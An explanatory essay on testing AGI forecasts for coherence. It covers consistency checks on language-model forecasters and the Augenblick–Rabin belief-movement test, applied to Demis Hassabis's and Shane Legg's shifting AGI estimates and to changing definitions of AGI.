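To find out whether consistent models were also accurate, they used questions that had resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o turned these into groups of logically linked questions, and forecasters built on eight language models answered each question separately. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, and worse Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect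 match, and a negative one means the more inconsistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | What it would require of AGI forecasts | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | AGI by 2030 is no likelier than AGI by 2035 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | "AGI by 2030" and "no AGI by 2030" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
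| Expected evidence | The forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts with and without some piece of news | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Conditional | The chance of AGI, times the chance of a surge given AGI, is the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the second measure, the correlations for all ten checks together were 0.85 and 0.66. The consequence check, which covers deadlines and definitions, predicted accuracy only moderately well on one set of questions and poorly on the other.

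The conditional check may have done better because it is harder to pass without reasoning about the questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a model can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. Such a model would pass seven of the ten, including the check on deadlines. It would fail the conditional check (since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5), a longer version of it with three events, and one of the checks on "or". Those three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions, though one of them did poorly on the platform questions.

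Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The trader's profit predicted Brier scores only slightly better than the MMLU error rates did.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o mini, by replacing them with the trader's corrected prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. So consistency may be a sign of good forecasting without being a cause of it, and a developer who trained a model to pass the checks could make them useless as evidence. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which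 could show whether consistency goes with accuracy over several years as well as over a few months.

Testing for coherence can't show which of two disagreeing forecasters is closer to the truth. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2035 is coherent, and so is someone who gives it 60% and 80%, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

### How far a reasonable forecaster moves

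The expected-evidence check also applies over time. A forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose her credence is 50%, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's models will impress her enough to raise it to 65%. Then she should expect it to fall to 27.5% if they don't, because 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 50. If she is certain that her credence will rise to 65%, it should already be 65%.

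Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has repeatedly moved his AGI forecast earlier, which does not by itself break this rule. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, was suggesting about 2030 or sooner by May, and has since moved to 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told an interviewer. A reasonable person can be surprised several times in the same direction, but if Hassabis expects his next revision to be earlier too, he should make it now. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his stated dates may differ from his beliefs.

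The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much a reasonable forecaster should move. They measure movement by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They prove that between any two dates her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, whatever kind of news she receives. For one step from p to r, the difference between the two is

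(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

She already knows p, and the average r she expects is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

A real forecast revision shows why the result holds only on average. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, the author lowered their probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The movement is 0.01, but uncertainty fell by 0.06, from 0.1875 to 0.1275. Taken alone, this revision seems to show too little movement. Suppose, however, that the author had thought a rise to 35% equally likely. That rise would also have produced a movement of 0.01, but uncertainty would have increased by 0.04. Across the two possibilities, uncertainty falls by an average of 0.01, the same as the movement.

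The test needs probabilities for a fixed deadline. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values could come from a reasonable person, because others don't know what extreme values she considers possible. If she thinks AGI might be centuries away, a small change in the probability she gives to that can move her expected date by decades. So this test can't be applied to Hassabis's dates, the Metaculus medians, or the dates in the AI 2027 authors' updates.

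### Shane Legg's fifteen points

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has given probabilities for AGI by 2028 since 2011. He first put the chance at 50% in a blog post that year and repeated the estimate in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with 50% for "minimal" AGI, as reported in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He then reportedly raised his estimate to 65% after November's results in mathematics and physics.

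Taken at face value, Legg's rise from 50% to 65% passes the test exactly. Movement is 0.15², or 0.0225, and uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2275. But any single step from 50% would pass, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is one half. If Legg had jumped to 99%, both figures would have been 0.2401. The test therefore can't show whether November's results justified a rise of 15 points, 49 points or no rise at all.

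A longer series can fail the test. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 65%, back to 50% and up to 65% again.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 65% to 50% | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| 50% to 65% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Whole series | 0.0675 | 0.0225 |

Her forecast has moved three times as much as the fall in her uncertainty would justify on average. All of the excess comes from the middle step, the only one that doesn't start at 50%.

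Even this proves very little, because a reasonable person can easily receive good news, then bad news, then good news again. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of squared changes in belief, and prove that a reasonable forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A forecaster who went back and forth between 50% and 65% would have to change her mind 59 times to exceed even the lower figure.

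A single series of forecasts can never show that a forecaster moved too little. Suppose she thinks AGI will arrive in four years unless researchers hit a fundamental obstacle, and puts the chance of that at 50%. If the risk is the same every month, each month without an obstacle raises her forecast by about one percentage point. If no obstacle appears, her forecast reaches 100% after a total movement (the sum of squared changes) of only about 0.005, although her uncertainty (p(1 − p), where p is her forecast) has fallen by 0.25. Each month, a small risk of dropping to zero balanced the likely rise, so her small, steady revisions don't show that she was stubborn or could have predicted each one.

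### Thousands of forecasters

A single series of forecasts provides little evidence, so Augenblick and Rabin average over many. They used 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters were paid for taking part, regardless of accuracy. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, counting each event's outcome as the forecaster's final belief. Without the outcomes, the excess was 32%, so the test can detect a problem before the events resolve.

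Random reporting errors are unlikely to explain the excess movement. To produce an excess of 20%, a person who believed 50% would have to misreport it with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Among people who made more forecasts than average, those whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of the year usually did the same in the second half (a correlation of 0.71).

The same test gave smaller discrepancies in two other cases. A website's algorithmic predictions for baseball games moved about 7% too little, and prices on a sports betting exchange moved about 5% too much.

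Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from giving too little weight to what one already knew. Underreacting to news or clinging to a first opinion has the opposite effect. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, forecasters will tend to change their minds too much after a routine model launch and too little after a breakthrough. These errors could partly cancel in an average, so a group with a ratio near 1 might still be responding badly to both kinds of news.

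Applying the test to AGI forecasts would take many more series of forecasts than a few prominent people provide. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that would take 45 people who each went from 50% to 65%, back to 50% and up to 65% again. They would also have to respond to different news, which AGI forecasters seldom do.

### When the definition moves

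The test also works only if every number in a series is about the same event. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories, and he expected it three to six years later. He proposed that, to qualify, a system must pass a broad set of tests of typical human tasks, and that teams with full access to it must then search for weaknesses for months without finding any.

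Inc. Russia, which reported the 65%, doesn't say which kind of AGI Legg meant. The natural reading is minimal AGI, as in his September figure. But the November results that Inc. Russia links to his revision were new proofs and physical theories, which are closer to his description of full AGI. If he meant full AGI, he must also give minimal AGI at least 65%, and probably a good deal more, so his estimate for minimal AGI rose by more than fifteen points.

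The deadline is also uncertain. Inc. Russia uses "before 2028", while the earlier reports use "by 2028", which could include all of 2028. If the new deadline is a year earlier, a coherent forecaster must again give the later one a probability of at least 65%.

If the meaning of "AGI" changes from one question to the next, a forecaster can look erratic even though her beliefs haven't changed. Suppose she always gives 65% to minimal AGI by 2028 and 50% to a somewhat stricter version. If four interviewers alternate between the two definitions, starting with the stricter one, her published forecasts will be 50%, 65%, 50% and 65%.

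Likewise, a forecaster can change his mind without changing his number. Legg's 50% estimate appears not to have changed between 2011 and September 2026. But if he originally had something more demanding than minimal AGI in mind, giving the easier target the same 50% means he had become less optimistic. An interviewer could check by reading him his old definition and an exact deadline before asking for a new number.
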